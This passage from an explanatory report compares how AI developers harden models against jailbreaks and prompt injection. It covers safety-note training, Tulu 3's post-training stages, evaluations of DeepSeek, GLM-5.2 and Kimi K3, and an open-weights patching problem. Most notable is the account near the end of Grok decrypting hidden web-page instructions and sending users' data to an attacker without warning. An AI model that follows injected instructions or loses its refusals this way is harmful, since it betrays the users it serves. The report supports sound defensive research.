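Using notes only in pretraining did not help, and on one test the model did much worse than one trained without notes. Post-training on answers without notes had presumably taught it to stop writing them. Using notes only in post-training gave most of the protection, and adding them in pretraining helped further only when post-training used the same format. The model trained on notes at both stages had also seen far more of them, which is the same problem as in Sam and colleagues' study. The extra practice might explain why it caught 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for the model that saw notes only in post-training.

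Early practice also made the habit more durable. Both models withstood fine-tuning on maths, but the one that had learned the notes only in post-training soon lost them when fine-tuned on harmful answers. On the same test, Maini and colleagues' public model complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, or more than 60% with SafeBeam.

However, Li and colleagues assumed that the company providing the model would control the fine-tuning. It would mix in about 30 of its own training examples and start each answer with the marker that opens a safety note. Removing both measures raised the compliance rate from zero to 20.75% after maths fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the weights can skip both, so even training at both stages gives an open model little protection against a determined user.

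The case for early notes may weaken as models grow. Li and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion weights. Notes at both stages always worked best, but models given notes only at the late stage improved quickly with size at recognising harmful text. The team suggests that larger models might need the notes only in the later part of pretraining, which would make the data cheaper to prepare. They haven't tested this, but it would fit Sam and colleagues' finding that a delayed start often did no harm.

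### When a later stage makes jailbreaks cheaper

Post-training has several stages, and safety learned in one can fade in the next. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured this on Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights whose developers published a copy after every stage. The developers first trained it to imitate good answers, then to favour answers that people or other models preferred. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward answers that software could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

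The researchers counted the computation an attacker needed to jailbreak the model on half of 200 harmful requests, with up to ten attempts at each. They used GCG, PAIR and a set of eight ready-made templates, such as role-play and encoded text. These are the average amounts per request, in trillions of arithmetic operations:

| Stage just completed | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 59 | 11 | 9 |
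| Imitation | Half not reached | Half not reached | 52 |
| Preferences | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Checkable rewards | 504 | 72 | 26 |

The model was hardest to jailbreak after the imitation stage. Learning from preferences reduced the computation needed for all three attacks. The final stage, reinforcement learning, then cut the computation needed for the templates by more than a third but made no clear difference to GCG. Within ten attempts, the templates succeeded on 50% of requests after imitation, 67% after preference learning and 90% after reinforcement learning.

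Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that rewarding only right answers reduces the model's incentive to keep refusing carefully. They didn't try the stages in a different order, so their results don't show whether another round of safety training at the end would restore the protection. But a developer who hardens a model early in post-training, as StruQ does, can't assume the protection will last until release.

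None of these attacks took much computing power in absolute terms. A full GCG run took three to ten hours on one graphics card, depending on the model, or an average of one to three minutes per request.

The same study includes a case much closer to adversarial training. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 4B with additional reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts written in ordinary language. Between the original model and this version, the success rate within ten attempts fell from 98% to 75% for PAIR and from 86% to 83% for the templates, but rose from 36% to 67% for GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that GCG's suffixes look nothing like the prompts used in the training. That would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why GCG succeeded more often afterward.

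## Chatbots and agents released with weak defences

Outside tests of commercial models usually cover only the finished product, so a bad result shows that a model was vulnerable but not why. The best-known example is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with its weights free to download. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer.

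### DeepSeek R1

Researchers from Cisco, a networking and security company, and the University of Pennsylvania published a jailbreak test of R1 on 31 January. They drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, the benchmark released alongside R2D2, and ran an automated jailbreaking program on each. They removed the randomness from R1's answers to make the results reproducible. They used software to detect refusals, and people helped check the successful attacks. Cisco reports that the program succeeded on all 50 requests and that the assessment cost less than $50.

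The 50 items were harmful requests, not common jailbreak prompts as Fortune (2025) described them, and the program had to find a way to get each one answered. Cisco describes the program as an advance on TAP, so this was a harder test than reusing old jailbreaks would have been.

Other models also did badly. Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with 96% of requests, Futurism reports. The rates were 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% for OpenAI's o1, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. With 50 requests, Llama and R1 differ by only two, which could easily be chance. Even when all 50 attacks succeed, the true success rate could be about 93%. R1 and o1 differ by 37 requests, which is far too many to be chance.

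Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named reinforcement learning, step-by-step self-evaluation and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. There are several reasons to doubt this. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason step by step, and o1 resisted attacks best of the four models compared. Llama 3.1, from Meta, one of the world's richest technology companies, did about as badly as R1. Distillation, as Cisco describes it, produced the smaller versions of R1, so it can't explain a weakness in the full-sized model.

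Tulu 3 lends some support to the suspicion about reinforcement learning, since it became easier to jailbreak with ready-made templates after that stage. But the Cisco test did not compare R1 with a copy that DeepSeek had trained differently or hardened earlier. Cisco also sells protective filters for AI systems and used the results to recommend such products.

### The US government's comparison

Eight months later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a broader evaluation. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared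 with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, its name for indirect prompt injection. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. That ratio could reflect rates of 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

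The evaluation also had a political purpose, which is a reason to look closely at how CAISI set up the comparison. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates".

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights. The tests therefore left out any filters on DeepSeek's own service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through hosted services, where their developers can add filters, so some of the gap between 94% and 8% may come from filters rather than training. Filters probably don't explain most of the gap, because OpenAI has also published the weights of gpt-oss. If TechRepublic's range of 5% to 12% for the American models under public jailbreaks includes gpt-oss, a downloadable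 model can resist these attacks fairly well.

DeepSeek's hosted service offers little extra protection. *Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports attacks on a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, through the company's official interface. Three attack strategies succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, and none needed much technical skill. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

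By then, more than a year had passed since R1's release. If R1 had been weak mainly because its launch was rushed, its successor should have done better. It seems more likely that DeepSeek gave preventing jailbreaks a low priority throughout, perhaps deliberately, since some customers prefer a model with few restrictions. Test results can look the same whether a developer hardens its models late or barely hardens them at all.

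### Other open models in 2026

GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released with downloadable weights in June 2026, did much better. This is useful evidence because Z.ai is fairly small for the field, with revenue of $105 million in 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a hijacking test in a simulated office, with four attacker goals and injections hidden in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each combination of model, goal and hiding place, CAISI tried 31 public attacks on a set of practice scenarios, then used the best one in the real test. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

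Those attacks were static, so CAISI also ran an automated search that adapted its attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The search used only one attacker goal, one hiding place and five runs.

The jailbreak results depended on the subject. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests even with the jailbreak, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. It also refused none of ten tasks to develop working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

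The exploit result may reflect policy more than weak training. The tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, and security staff write exploits to test their own systems. A developer could reasonably want its model to help them, although criminals could get the same help.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added filters and the American models with their developers' filters switched on. That comparison is fair for a company choosing between running GLM-5.2 itself and paying for a hosted service. But it is a poor way to judge which developer trained its model better, and it probably makes GLM-5.2's training look worse than it is relative to the others.

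Weak safeguards matter more as open models become more capable. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated company network. The model completed the whole 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. Moonshot then had at most four days to train in better defences without delaying the release of the weights.

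### Why published weights are hard to patch

When someone finds a jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer can change the model or its filters for every user at once, or withdraw the model. Forkast reports that the US government disabled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 because of jailbreak weaknesses and lifted the controls on 1 July. No developer or government can change or withdraw weights that are already on thousands of private computers.

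DeepSeek's updated model, R1-0528, was somewhat more secure than the original R1, but releasing it did not change the copies of R1 that people already had. Each user had to choose to download the replacement, and someone who wanted help with a crime had good reason to keep the old one. Meanwhile, downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST.

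Better hardening before release solves only part of the problem, because users can change the weights. They can fine-tune the model on harmful answers, or use a method called abliteration to remove its tendency to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques do this cheaply and that users can also switch off any separate filters. CAISI therefore treats its results for open models as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse them. GLM-5.2's good jailbreak scores apply to the model before anyone has tampered with it.

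The institute sees early promise in removing harmful material before training, as in the biology filtering experiment, but doesn't yet know how well the method can remove a dangerous ability without removing useful ones.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking because the person running the model is the likely victim and has no reason to remove the defence. A company could even add a defence to its own copy of a model, as Meta-SecAlign and SecPO did with models whose weights were already public. Hardening before release still matters, because many users will never do this work and others may weaken the protection through benign fine-tuning. For jailbreaks, however, the developer cannot influence every copy once the weights are public.

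### How long experts need to break a hosted model

The UK institute's jailbreak times rose from 10 minutes to seven hours, which shows what a developer can achieve when it keeps control of its model. In both tests, the aim was to get help with biological misuse. The 10-minute jailbreak only required finding and applying a publicly known weakness, while the later system required a new universal jailbreak. Novices would probably need far longer.

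Adversarial training shouldn't be credited with the whole increase, because the institute also attributes progress to monitoring programs that check conversations as they happen and to companies fixing newly discovered jailbreaks more quickly. It names OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment as an example of safety training and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as an example of monitoring. An attacker facing several of these defences has to get past all of them with the same prompt, so the total time doesn't show how much each contributes.

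Biology is also one of the most heavily defended subjects. Few ordinary customers need detailed answers about dangerous pathogens, so a developer can block many such questions without losing much business. An equally strict filter on computer security questions would hinder the people who fix software flaws. This may help explain why the institute usually found jailbreaks for other subjects much more quickly.

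Even recent systems varied widely between developers. Some fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. The institute attributes this mostly to how much effort each company spent on defences and which products it chose to protect. More capable models were not reliably safer. In a comparison based on attacks from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies, who works at the institute, adds that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That figure combines the effects of weaker training, missing filters and the attacker's access to the weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hardening late.

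Later results are for cyberattack requests, so they don't continue the biology figures. The Decoder reports that in spring 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem.

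Before launching its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single A100 chip, according to Forkast. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company. The jailbreaks worked on long hacking tasks and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and countered them, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

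OpenAI therefore didn't harden GPT-5.6 late or cheaply, yet experts could still break it within a working day. R1 was in a worse position, because a cheap automated attack broke it and DeepSeek could do nothing afterwards about the copies in circulation. OpenAI could at least fix each jailbreak that the testers reported.

### The Grok leak

A company's control over a model it hosts helps only if the company uses it. On 20 August 2026, the security company Adversa AI disclosed a way to steal data from users of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A user only had to ask Grok to summarise a web page that the attacker had prepared. The page contained encrypted instructions, which filters that read text could not interpret. Grok decrypted them with its code tool, followed them and sent the attacker the user's name, rough location, subscription level and every prompt in the conversation. It did not warn the user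 or ask for confirmation.

Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI on 3 June. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and didn't reply to follow-ups on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, 11 weeks after the first report. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reports that Grok was still leaking data when the article was published.

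xAI had dismissed similar warnings before. In December 2024, Willison (2024), in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, passed on a researcher's complaint that the company had answered many questions about prompt injection in Grok and then closed all the reports as "Informational". A slow response in 2026 fits that history, though it could also mean that this particular flaw was awkward to fix without breaking useful features.

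More adversarial training before release might not have prevented the leak, because xAI would have had to anticipate this attack to train Grok against it. Adversa thinks Grok trusted the decrypted instructions because they were the output of code it had just run. A model trained on attacks in emails and web pages may not recognise one that arrives by another route, just as Gemini 2.5's training did not reliably carry over to new scenarios.

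Restricting what the agent can do is a more dependable remedy. The attack's discoverer told The Register, in *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, that the same data theft fails on Google's Gemini because its code tool can't reach outside websites. Gemini's training had little to do with it, and a version of the attack still got Gemini to produce forbidden content. Willison (2026) describes how Anthropic stopped a comparable leak from Claude by preventing its page-fetching tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

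Adversa recommends similar limits, such as asking the user before an agent contacts a new address. It sells software that monitors agents, so it has a commercial reason to favour controls outside the model, but the Gemini and Claude cases support its advice. xAI could have restricted Grok's tools at any point in those 11 weeks without retraining the model.
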